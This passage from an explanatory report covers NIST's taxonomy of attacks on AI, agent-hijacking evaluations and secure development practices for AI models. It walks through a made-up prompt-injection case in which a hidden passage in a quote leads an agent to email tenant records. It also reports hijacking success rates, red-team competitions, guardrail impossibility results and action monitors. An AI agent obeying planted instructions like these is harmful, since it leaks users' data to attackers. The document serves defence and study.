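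**The agent acts through a tool.** The model's output names the email tool, the recipient and the records to attach, and ordinary software carries out the command. Here the property manager needs a design that limits the damage from a successful injection. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model handle untrusted data only through a well-defined interface. One model, without access to any tools, could read the quotes and pass on only the contractor's name, the price and the date. A second model could use the tools without seeing the quotes. The fraudster could still falsify the price but could not request an email. But the agent could no longer respond to anything unusual in a quote, such as a warning that the roof contains asbestos.

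A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions another approach, the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task requires. An agent that compares quotes does not need access to tenants' bank details. Restricting the agent to known email addresses would help less, because the fraudster may already be one of the company's contractors.

**The agent carries on.** The software adds the result of the email command to the model's next input, and the agent finishes comparing the quotes. The employee may see a good comparison that doesn't mention the email. The company can use logs and monitoring to find out what happened and shut the agent down, which limits further losses but does not bring the records back. It needs to act quickly because some injections spread. For example, if the passage also tells the agent to send the quote to everyone in the address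 book, other companies' agents may read it next.

### How often hijacking works

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published on 17 January 2025, reports tests of agents that ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task for its user and encounters data containing a malicious task, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes it.

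The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time in the workspace setting. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on some user tasks and measured success on others, so the attacks did not depend on the details of the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the other three settings. A company that relied on the published attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of seven.

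CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to stealing the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, the probability of at least one success in 25 would be

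1 − 0.43²⁵ > 0.999999.

The measured 80% is much lower, so the agent must have resisted some attacks almost every time while falling for others easily. A company therefore learns little from an average unless it also knows which tasks succeeded. CAISI found that getting the agent to download and run a malicious program often worked, which would let an attacker do many other things. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often, but CAISI warned against dismissing it because it could do so much harm.

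A larger and more recent test covered more models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with both government institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They had to hijack an agent without leaving any sign its user would notice, as in the last step of the property manager's case. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

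That result alone is weak evidence of how often hijacking works. The models faced an average of about 21,000 attacks each, and one success in 21,000 would be a rate of only 0.005%. The competition's rates also aren't directly comparable to the 81% from 2025, because they include participants' failed experiments, whereas the 81% was for one team's best attack on one model.

In CAISI's comparisons, models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded against them. The more capable models were not always more secure, so a company choosing a model for an agent needs to check security separately from capability. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testers with a limited budget could therefore start with attacks that have already worked on a resistant model.

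### From the 2024 edition to the draft on agents

SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* lists the fourth goal in the taxonomy's first edition, from January 2024, as "abuse", which involved using AI tools to produce malicious content. The 2025 edition replaced this with misuse, which requires getting around a restriction. Using an unrestricted model to write malware therefore fits the 2024 description but not the 2025 definition.

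The 2025 edition also added material on supply chains, agents and how companies build generative models into their own systems, as the security company Adversa AI points out. But the section on agents was only two paragraphs long, and Vassilev and colleagues wrote that security research on agents was still at an early stage.

On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released the next edition, SP 2400-102e2026, as an initial public draft, with comments due by 18 December. NIST describes it as focused on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations. It has two indexes, one for AI attacks in general and a new one for attacks on agents.

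Vassilev and colleagues keep much of the earlier structure, including the axes for classifying attacks and a glossary. The draft's abstract is almost identical to the 2025 version, apart from the publication series name and the change from "AI" to "SI". The draft's keywords still include "chatbot" but not "agent". Organisations that sort incidents by the 2025 categories should be able to keep their basic scheme.

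The property manager's case shows why a separate index could help. In the 2025 index, the closest entries to this case are indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039). If the same hidden passage had made the agent pay a false invoice or run a malicious program, NISTAML.015 would still apply, but the company would need to call its bank in the first case and isolate a computer in the second. An index of agent attacks would be most useful if it separated incidents that require different responses.

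The notice in the Federal Register was part of a request for information on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies from companies and researchers. Their most common requests included a version of NIST's guidance for agents, identities and limited credentials for each agent, monitoring that can reverse an agent's actions, human oversight in proportion to the risk, and standard evaluations. A taxonomy can help people discuss these measures, but companies would need other guidance to build and test them.

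Respondents also often asked for a deterministic enforcement layer, which is ordinary software that checks an agent's actions against fixed rules. The property manager could use one to block any email with tenant records attached unless an employee approves it. The rule would apply whatever the model had read. But if the agent copied the records into the body of the message, the software would have to recognise them there.

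## Why defences against these attacks lack guarantees

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that many defences against attacks on machine learning are empirical. Developers adopt them because they appear to work, but nobody can prove that they will hold against a new attack. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proof exists for the learning algorithms in wide use. A fixed rule, such as one that blocks emails with tenant records attached, is more predictable than most defences in NIST's taxonomy because its owner knows exactly what it will stop.

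This conclusion covers many defences but not all of them:

| Defence | Guarantee | Limits in the 2025 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | Protection depends on how strong the attacks used in training were |
| Detecting altered inputs | None | As hard as building a classifier that resists them |
| Safety training, prompt formatting and misuse classifiers | None | Models remain highly vulnerable to direct prompting attacks |
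| Erasing harmful knowledge after training | None | Attackers can recover material that was supposedly gone |
| Randomized smoothing | The answer stays the same within a set distance of the input | Usually certifies only some inputs |
| Formal verification | A proof that one network resists a limited range of changes | High cost; hard to extend to large models |
| Differential privacy | A limit on what the model reveals about any one training record | Can lower accuracy; does not protect the model itself |

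Even a defence that works usually makes a system worse in some other way. Optimising a system for accuracy alone tends to leave it less fair and less robust (able to perform well under attack), while optimising it for robustness may make it less accurate and less fair. For example, if adversarial training lowers average accuracy by eight percentage points, accuracy might fall by three points for one group of patients and 13 for another group of equal size. Vassilev and colleagues also describe trade-offs between privacy and fairness, and between robustness and how well people can explain a model's decisions.

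They recommend comparing models on several of these qualities at once. Suppose model A is right 95% of the time on ordinary inputs and 20% under attack, model B scores 90% and 50%, and model C scores 88% and 45%. B beats C on both measures, so there is no reason to choose C. An app that sorts holiday photos might use A, while a bank that expects fraudsters might prefer B. There is usually no mathematically best choice in such cases, so the organisation has to decide which quality matters more.

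### Imperfect defences, weak tests and impossibility results

People often conflate three claims that rest on different evidence: that no known defence works fully, that researchers test defences badly, and that no complete defence can exist.

The claim that no known defence works fully describes only current defences, so a new one that works fully could overturn it. The evidence for the claim includes the 2026 competition on hijacking agents, where participants found successful attacks against every model.

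Researchers often test defences poorly. In one project, researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and in another they defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one instead of reusing known attacks. Vassilev and colleagues want anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it too, but this is slow and difficult, so many new defences look powerful until somebody else attacks them. The field also lacks reliable benchmarks, and papers make such different assumptions that readers often cannot compare their results. Better tests would not make any defence stronger, but would mainly stop companies from relying on weak ones. A company would have made that mistake if it had trusted the 11% hijacking rate that CAISI later raised to 81%.

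The claim that no complete defence can exist needs a mathematical proof, and such a proof always depends on assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues cite one result showing that if a model has any chance, however small, of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Another result shows that no detector can always recognise inputs unlike those a model trained on if they can look the same as ordinary inputs. Better engineering can't overcome a valid proof, but a developer can sometimes build a system that doesn't meet its assumptions, for instance by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Vassilev and colleagues write only that fully robust systems may be impossible without additional assumptions.

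### What randomized smoothing guarantees

Randomized smoothing protects a classifier against every sufficiently small change to its input, including changes that no attacker has thought of yet. The developer takes an input x, written as a list of numbers, and adds random noise to each number. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels many noisy copies of x, and the system reports the most common label. It will report the same label for any altered input closer to x than

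R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the certified radius. pA is the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy A, the most common label, and pB is the probability that it labels the copy B, the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 means that the variable falls below 1.28 about 90% of the time. The distance between two inputs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers.

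With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The guarantee holds because a small change to x shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, moving x by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by the same amount. At r = 0.64 both probabilities reach 50%, and beyond that B could become more probable than A.

The earlier evasion example changed each of 10,000 pixels by one brightness level, or 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a distance of √10,000 × 1/255 ≈ 0.39, so the certificate would rule the attack out. Changing every pixel by two levels gives a distance of 0.78, which the certificate does not cover.

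The certificate is also weaker for less clear-cut pictures. If pA is 0.6 and pB is 0.4, the radius falls to about 0.13. Adding more noise increases σ but makes pictures harder to recognise, which lowers pA. The developer must estimate both probabilities from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. It guarantees that the answer stays the same within the radius, but that answer may be wrong. If the system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, it will make the same mistake for every altered version of the picture within the radius.

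Certified robustness does not transfer to a chatbot that accepts any prompt. The guarantee covers only inputs close to a particular input, but someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can write a new prompt from scratch. The distance between two prompts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Translating a request for malware into French changes nearly every word but leaves the request the same, while adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Sending a chatbot several randomly altered copies of a prompt adapts the idea of smoothing, but a certificate covering a few changed characters would not protect against an attacker who can change all of them.

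### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record, has a more general definition than the basic form described earlier:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Pr means probability, and M is the training method, including the random noise it adds. D and D′ are any two data sets that differ in one record. S is any set of models that training might produce. ε is the privacy setting from the basic form, where δ = 0. A larger δ allows a higher probability that information leaks by accident.

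This limits what an attacker can learn through membership inference. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to name a certain patient as a member. Suppose the attacker has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it names 1% of people whose records were not used. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the share of real members it can identify is at most

e¹ × 1% ≈ 2.7%.

If a hospital trained a model on 100 patients' records and the attacker tested those patients and 9,900 other people, the attacker would on average correctly name fewer than three of the patients and wrongly name 99 of the others. Being named would therefore be very weak evidence that a person's record was in the training data.

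The limit rises quickly with ε. It is about 20% at ε = 3, and at ε = 5 the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits anything. Privacy also weakens as more models are trained on the same records. If the hospital trains a second model on them with ε = 1, the two models together have ε = 2 and the limit is 7.4%. For a patient with three records in the data, a single model with ε = 1 gives only the protection of ε = 3.

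Like smoothing, differential privacy does not cover what people can get a chatbot to do. A model can learn how to write malware from thousands of documents without depending much on any one of them, so it could satisfy the definition and still answer a criminal's question. The definition also does not cover records that a system looks up after training. Even if the property manager's agent had been trained with perfect privacy, it could still have emailed the tenants' bank details to the fraudster, because those details were in its database, not its training data.

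### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the taxonomy's lead author, has argued that no fixed set of guardrails can be enough. A guardrail is a rule, filter or other control that keeps a system within its owner's policy. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. IEEE Security & Privacy published Vassilev's article in May 2026, and NIST publicised it in June.

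Vassilev starts with an organisation's policy, Π, which divides prompts into acceptable ones and a set of unacceptable ones, Γ. A system is aligned if it processes the acceptable prompts and blocks the rest, and secure if attackers can't force it to do otherwise. A checker, C(T, p), represents all the guardrails together. It returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify.

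The main theorem assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. It also assumes that everything an AI system does is computation, which lets Vassilev apply the result to any design. The theorem is that every checker has some true statement T for which it accepts no proof. The argument has five steps:

1. Γ is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest prompt. An attacker could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of that prompt, tell the system to ignore it, and so make a longer unacceptable prompt.
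2. Choose a large number n. For a prompt x in Γ, let T be the statement that every program that outputs x is more than n bits long.
3. T is true for infinitely many prompts in Γ, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.
4. Suppose the checker could verify T for one of these prompts. A program could then search through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
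5. That search program is short. If its fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, writing down n takes only another 20 bits. It would therefore output x with about 10,020 bits, although T states that this takes more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify T.

The steps are a sound way to show that some facts about program length cannot be proved. They do not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, because the statement the checker can't verify is about how long a program must be to produce x, not about whether x breaks the policy.

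Suppose a company forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and for a large enough n, no checker can prove that any of them needs a program longer than n bits. A basic text search can still block them all, because finding the word doesn't require such a proof. The search program in step 4 also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which requires software that can already identify them.

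Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, though far too large to test. The proof of this version has a further difficulty if short programs can produce every forbidden prompt. T is then false for all of them, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker does not accept T, even though a checker that rejects a false statement has not missed a true one.

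NIST went further in its public summary, claiming that for any AI system, some prompt can get it to break its own rules. A system that refuses every prompt is an exception, but it would be useless. Companies want a system that blocks everything forbidden and answers everything else, and there is a better proof that this can be impossible.

### When a perfect guard is impossible

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a guard that reads a model's output and either blocks it or lets it through. They assume that the model could produce any finite string of text. A perfect guard then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm always finishes and correctly identifies whether an output is forbidden. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, so a perfect guard can exist for a ban on the word "bomb".

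Many policies about what a program will do are undecidable. Suppose a coding assistant writes a program that runs another program to completion and then deletes a hospital's records. The assistant's program is dangerous only if the other program ends. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no guard can correctly classify all such code by reading it. Amer and colleagues show that for any undecidable policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

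Amer and colleagues assume that the model can produce any string, and their theorem depends on this. If a system limits its outputs to a fixed length, the forbidden outputs form a finite list, which a perfect guard could in principle check. No general method can produce such lists for every length when the policy is undecidable, but that doesn't show that a particular system lacks a perfect guard. The theorem also concerns programs and other precisely defined outputs, whereas whether a paragraph of advice would help a person build a weapon depends on the reader. Amer and colleagues warn that their result about an idealised recipient of instructions is not a theorem about human persuasion.

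### Why a possible bypass need not be a practical one

A proof that some bypass exists doesn't show how many there are or how hard they are to find. Encryption with a 128-bit key always has a bypass, because an attacker can guess the key. People still rely on it because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

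Amer and colleagues make a similar point about average errors. Suppose 99.9% of a model's ordinary answers come from a very large but finite collection. A guard that passes only the harmless answers in that collection would never let a forbidden answer through, and it would wrongly block fewer than one ordinary answer in 1,000. Such a guard exists for any policy, even an undecidable one, but no single algorithm can build one for every collection.

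Averages over ordinary use are little comfort when somebody is attacking. If one request in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and then causes $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is at least

0.000001 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $0.05 per request,

however well the guard treats everyone else. At ten million requests a day, that is $500,000. The important number is the attacker's success rate, which only testing can estimate. Recent results are discouraging: Vassilev cites a large public competition in which people attacking AI agents with prompts succeeded almost every time.

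Language models are also harder to secure than encryption because their inputs are ordinary language. Vassilev observes that people can hide the same intent in a metaphor, a rare dialect, a role-play or an unusually polite request, and a finite list of rules has to cope with all of these. This argument doesn't depend on Gödel, and in practice it is a stronger reason to expect bypasses than the theorem itself.

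### NIST's advice to keep monitoring and updating

NIST concludes that companies should stop treating security as work that ends at release. It advises red teams to keep looking for new adversarial prompts, developers to keep updating guardrails against them, and organisations to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. Vassilev notes that the proof does not provide a method for constructing a bypass, so defenders have a chance to get ahead of attackers.

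Suppose a criminal spends $20,000 finding a way past a bank's guardrails and then steals $3,000 a day until the bank blocks it. If the bank takes 30 days, the criminal makes $70,000. If it takes two days, the criminal loses $14,000. The faster response makes this attack unprofitable, even though bypasses are still possible.

The economic argument is weaker against someone who wants to cause harm and does not care about losing money. One success may be enough for a terrorist, and a later update would not undo the harm. Updates also cannot reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

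NIST's advice is good whether or not Vassilev's proof is correct, because the long record of broken defences supports it. Vassilev and colleagues had already given much of this advice in the 2025 taxonomy. They defended testing before release, arguing that it closes off many attacks and can make the rest too difficult for some attackers. They also suggested that developers design systems assuming that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it.

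### Guarantees for what an agent does

Designers who make that assumption can sometimes get a guarantee by controlling actions instead of judging text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. For example, nobody can always predict whether the coding assistant's program will try to delete the hospital's records, but a monitor only has to recognise the delete command when it arrives.

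Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines a gatekeeper who must decide in advance, from the code alone, whether to approve a program. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approving programs and another for rejecting them, and must support every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation by running the program until it does the forbidden thing, but cannot confirm the safety of every safe program, because a program that has behaved well for a million steps may misbehave on the next.

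One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program of a few lines that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from the 18th century, is true. A gatekeeper would therefore have to prove the conjecture to certify the program as safe.

A time limit makes the question answerable, but answering it can still take a long time. If programs may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for an hour and watch. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any verdict that leaves the program time to act on it is wrong.

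Pérez-Acle also measured how often this matters, using 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, with 24 instructions, watching for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and watching for 16 steps missed 2.9%. Watching for 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. But at every time limit tested, every gatekeeper that stopped before the limit was wrong about the program written to defeat it. A defence can therefore pass millions of random tests and still fail against an attacker who studies it, which is a good reason to test defences with attackers who know how they work.

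Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, built a system that requires an agent to express each intended action as a set of logical constraints before it can act. A solver, a program that determines whether such constraints are consistent, compares them with fixed safety rules and blocks any action that would break one. Wu and colleagues treat the model itself as the attacker and assume that it knows the rules. They tested the system on a multi-step financial transfer and a 12-round attempt to take data out of a simulated company. No attack succeeded in either scenario, and the system blocked no legitimate action. In the transfer task, the core calculation took an average of 0.44 milliseconds.

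This does not contradict the impossibility results, because the solver does not have to interpret prompts. Suppose a rule caps transfers to a new account at $10,000 a day, and an agent tries to send $50,000 in ten payments of $5,000. A checker that tests each payment separately would allow them all, while one that keeps a running total would stop the third. Neither result depends on whether a fraudster talked the agent into the transfers.

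The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor, the description that the solver checks matches what the agent does, and nobody tampers with the solver or its rules. The rules also have to cover the harm. A fraudster who persuades the agent to send $9,000 to the wrong account breaks no rule about totals. Two scenarios are too few to show how often companies could meet these conditions, so the system's logic is more convincing than its perfect scores.

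Whether a company can enforce a rule exactly therefore depends a great deal on how it writes the rule:

| Rule | Can software enforce it exactly? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Never output a phrase on a fixed list | Yes | A text search |
| Never run a program that would at some point delete a record | Not by reading the code and approving every safe program | Rejecting some safe programs too |
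| Never run a program that would delete a record in its first hour | Yes | Up to an hour of isolated running for each program |
| Never delete a record | Yes | A monitor that sees every command and can stop it |
| Never give advice that would help someone build a weapon | No known method | Judgment about meaning and about the reader |

Developers of some existing software already accept the drawback in the second row. For example, a verifier in the Linux operating system admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe, and rejects the others even though some are harmless. Pérez-Acle also suggests writing rules that a program satisfies by visibly doing something, such as calling an audit function before it changes data. A short record can then prove that the program complied, and nothing it does later can invalidate that proof.

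The last row matters most for chatbots, because their output is itself the harm and there is no later command to intercept. For such rules, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it covers. For example, a buyer might require that a team of ten experts with a week's access get a forbidden answer on no more than one attempt in 1,000. This is more useful than a supplier's claim that the system is secure, because a test can show whether the supplier has met it.

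## Secure development practices for AI models

A buyer who tests whether a finished model stays within an agreed error rate learns little about how the supplier built it. The supplier may have trained the model on data of unknown origin, or kept the weights where any employee could alter them. NIST covers these matters in SP 800-218A, in which Booth and colleagues adapt its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to AI.

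### The SSDF and its AI profile

NIST sorts the SSDF's practices into four groups, each with a two-letter code:

- **Prepare the Organization (PO):** set security requirements, assign and train staff, and provide secure tools and workspaces.
- **Protect the Software (PS):** guard code against theft and tampering, let customers verify each release, and archive it.
- **Produce Well-Secured Software (PW):** design, write, configure and test software so that few vulnerabilities remain at release.
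- **Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV):** find the remaining ones, fix them and remove their causes.

Each practice contains one or more tasks, which describe results and leave the choice of tools to the developer, so a company can use the SSDF with any programming language or technology. But two suppliers can both truthfully report performing a task when one has done far more work than the other.

A Community Profile adapts the SSDF to one kind of development. NIST's profile for AI has 48 tasks, of which 42 come from SSDF version 1.1 and six are new. In the profile, Booth and colleagues add advice about AI to all but ten of the older tasks. Developers also need the SSDF itself, which contains the general examples of how to carry out each task.

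The profile is for producers of models, producers of systems built on them, and buyers. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model and puts it on its own website is both kinds of producer.

Booth and colleagues cover data collection, model design, training, fine-tuning and evaluation, and building models into other software. They leave out the deployment and operation of AI systems, most data management, and all risks other than cybersecurity, such as breaches of privacy or copyright. The exclusion of deployment and operation is not strict, because they recommend logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, which is only useful if it continues once people are using the model. They treat human-written and AI-generated code alike because they assume that developers check all code before use.

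### How to read the table

Nearly all the guidance is in one long table. The entry for PS.1.3, the task that protects a model's weights, shows how it works:

| Column | Entry for PS.1.3 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Protect code and data from unauthorized access and tampering (PS.1) | Gives the aim and the reason for it |
| Task | Protect weights and configuration parameters | States what to do |
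| Priority | High | Ranks the task against the others |
| Items specific to AI | Four recommendations, such as keeping weights apart from training data | Adapts the task to AI |
| Informative references | An entry in a list of common vulnerabilities | Points to related guidance |

The items specific to AI are recommendations (R), which a developer should follow, considerations (C), which it should think about following, and notes (N), which only give information. Under PS.1.1, for instance, Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to weights (R4), but suggest considering a ban on all human access (C1). A buyer can cite "PS.1.1.R4" in a contract to specify exactly which item it wants.

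The priority ratings are less useful. NIST rates 21 tasks high, 22 medium and five low, so a small company deciding where to start still has 21 high-priority tasks to choose from. Booth and colleagues present the ratings as a starting point and the whole profile as something to adapt rather than a checklist.

The references include the AI RMF, a list of vulnerabilities in language-model applications from the software-security group OWASP, and the 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. NIST has replaced that edition with a 2025 one, which is the better place to look up attacks.

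### The six tasks NIST added

| New task | Priority | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | High | Continuously monitors how software behaves in development environments |
| PS.1.2 | High | Protects data for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning models |
| PS.1.3 | High | Protects model weights and configuration parameters |
| PW.3.1 | High | Checks data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before use |
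| PW.3.2 | Medium | Tracks where data came from, and records which data have no known origin |
| PW.3.3 | Medium | Includes adversarial samples in training and testing data |

PO.5.3 deals with intruders and dishonest employees who reach a model before its release. The developer monitors every component that holds the model or related material, using tools that raise an alert when activity passes a risk threshold. For example, an engineer's account that normally reads a few megabytes a day might suddenly start copying a 140-gigabyte file, roughly the size of the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. A good threshold would trigger an alert within minutes, but NIST leaves each company to choose its own.

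Under PS.1.2, the developer monitors the confidentiality and integrity of its data. Even public data, which don't have to be kept confidential, need integrity monitoring because an attacker who alters the developer's copy can poison the model.

PS.1.3 overlaps with the misuse draft's objective on theft but also covers tampering. The suggested protections include encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. Booth and colleagues call for monitoring confidentiality only for closed models. A developer that publishes its weights still has to monitor their integrity, because someone who can change the file before release can plant a backdoor in every downloaded copy.

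The other three tasks form a new practice, PW.3, on confirming the integrity of data before use. For PW.3.1, a developer might use software that looks for unusual records, filter or clean the data, check facts, and have a person examine the results. These checks will catch crude attacks but are much weaker against poisoned samples that are correctly labeled and only slightly altered, so a clean result does not prove that the data are safe.

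Tracking provenance (PW.3.2) is most valuable when something goes wrong later. If a developer learns in June that a website was serving poisoned pages in March, good records show which of its models trained on those pages. Without them, it has to suspect every model it trained after March.

Under PW.3.3, developers use adversarial samples both to train a model and to test it. They should use different samples for each, because a model trained on the test attacks will look more robust than it is. The task's only recommendation is to control how developers use the samples, which is general enough to cover this mistake but does not mention it specifically.

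NIST also reworded some existing parts of the SSDF. For example, PS.1 now covers data as well as code, and PO.5 lists model training environments among those that need protection.

### A worked example

An invented broadband company wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions. It downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 200,000 records of past support conversations. The SSDF expects tools to produce evidence of each practice (PO.3.3), which at these steps might look like this:

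| Step | Main tasks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an existing model | PW.4.1 | A memo giving the reasons for the choice |
| Download and check it | PW.4.4 | Matching hashes; results of scans and tests |
| Check the customer records | PW.3.1, PW.3.2 | A list of suspicious records; the source of each batch |
| Store the records | PS.1.2 | A log of who opened or changed them |
| Fine-tune the model | PO.5.1, PO.5.3 | Settings of the separate training environment; alerts and how staff resolved them |
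| Store the new weights | PS.1.3 | A signed hash; approvals for access |
| Test the chatbot | PW.3.3, PW.8.2 | The attacks tried, the results and a decision on each failure |
| Release it | PS.2.1, PS.3.1 | A digital signature; an archived copy with its training record |
| Receive a report of a flaw | RV.1.1 | The report and the findings of the investigation |
| Respond | RV.2.1, RV.2.2 | A risk assessment; the time of withdrawal and the rule behind it |
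| Remove the cause | RV.3.1, RV.3.4 | An analysis of the cause; the change in procedure |

A matching hash shows only that a downloaded model is the file the publisher released, which could still contain a backdoor. Model files in some formats can also run code as soon as they are opened, so PW.6.1 suggests considering formats that reduce this risk.

The company then finds that 12,000 of its records came from a smaller firm it once bought, and nobody knows how that firm collected them. PW.3.2 requires the company only to document this. Because the records are just 6% of the total, the company leaves them out.

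PS.3.2 recommends that developers track models trained on sensitive data and determine whether to restrict them to people who may already see those data. For example, each customer of a broadband company may see only their own records, so on a strict reading no customer should use a model trained on everyone's records. The company removes names, addresses and account numbers before training and concludes that the remaining text is no longer sensitive.

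Three weeks after release, a customer types the beginning of a common complaint, and the chatbot completes it with a stranger's address. The company had decided in advance, as RV.2.2 recommends, to withdraw the chatbot if it leaked any personal details. That afternoon, the company switches it off and sends customers to its staff. There is no earlier fine-tuned version to restore, and the original model, though still available, lacks information about the company's routers.

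Because the company kept its training data, engineers can search it for the leaked address. They find that the removal software missed 340 addresses in the middle of sentences. They delete these, fine-tune a fresh copy of the downloaded model, repeat the tests and add the new check to their procedure. Under RV.3.3, they also examine a second model, which sorts emails and was trained on the same records.

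This recovery depended on archiving each release, which NIST ranks as a low-priority task, and on keeping the training data for later reference, which NIST lists only as a consideration. Yet the high-priority task of responding to vulnerabilities includes rolling back to an earlier version, which requires a saved copy. A company that fine-tunes models should probably give archiving a higher priority than NIST does.

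### Why software controls fit models imperfectly

Code review relies on a person being able to read a line of a program and work out what it does. A reviewer cannot do this with a model's weights, because no single weight has a meaning that can be checked. Reading all the weights in a 7-billion-weight model at one per second would also take more than 220 years. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. PW.7.2 still recommends scanning all models for backdoors, although no known scan can reliably find one in the weights.

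Version control has a similar gap. A developer can record every change to the program that trains a model, but the weights exist only after training, and the developer may be unable to trace everything that shaped them. Booth and colleagues advise applying the usual practices wherever they work and documenting what those practices miss. A buyer should ask for this document, which would show what the supplier's assurances do not cover.

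Repairing a model is also different from repairing ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines and testing the parts of the program that use them. The broadband company could not find and delete the weights that held the stranger's address. It had to retrain the model, and because retraining can change answers to unrelated questions, it also had to repeat all its tests. Retraining from the start can take a large developer months and cost millions of dollars, and Booth and colleagues recommend taking this into account. The developer may instead put a filter around the model, which is quicker but leaves the flaw in place.

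The main difference between AI models and ordinary software is that a model's data act partly as code. Ordinary billing software stores a customer's complaint as text, and the complaint does not affect how the software calculates bills. Fine-tuning a model on the same complaint slightly changes the model's behaviour, and a deployed model that processes the complaint may follow a sentence in it as an instruction. This is why NIST extended protections for code to training data. PW.5.1 adds that developers should validate inputs and outputs and encode them so that they cannot run as unauthorized code. Encoding can stop a web browser from running a malicious script in a chatbot's reply, but it does not stop a prompt injection written in plain English.

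### Comments on the April 2024 draft

NIST took comments on the draft until 2 June 2024. NIST (2024) lists at least 25 commenters, including OpenAI, Google, IBM and Oracle.

OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps businesses take part in policymaking, reproduced much of the draft's table in its comments. Set beside the final version, it reveals several changes in wording:

| Item | April 2024 draft | Final version |
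|---|---|---|
| PW.3.1.R1 | Verify the provenance of all data | Verify it when known |
| PW.3.2 | Track the provenance of all data | Track it when known, and document which data have no known provenance |
| PW.3.3 | Use adversarial samples to improve the detection of attacks | Use them to improve prevention |
| PW.2.1 | An independent person, automated processes or both review the design | Both review it |
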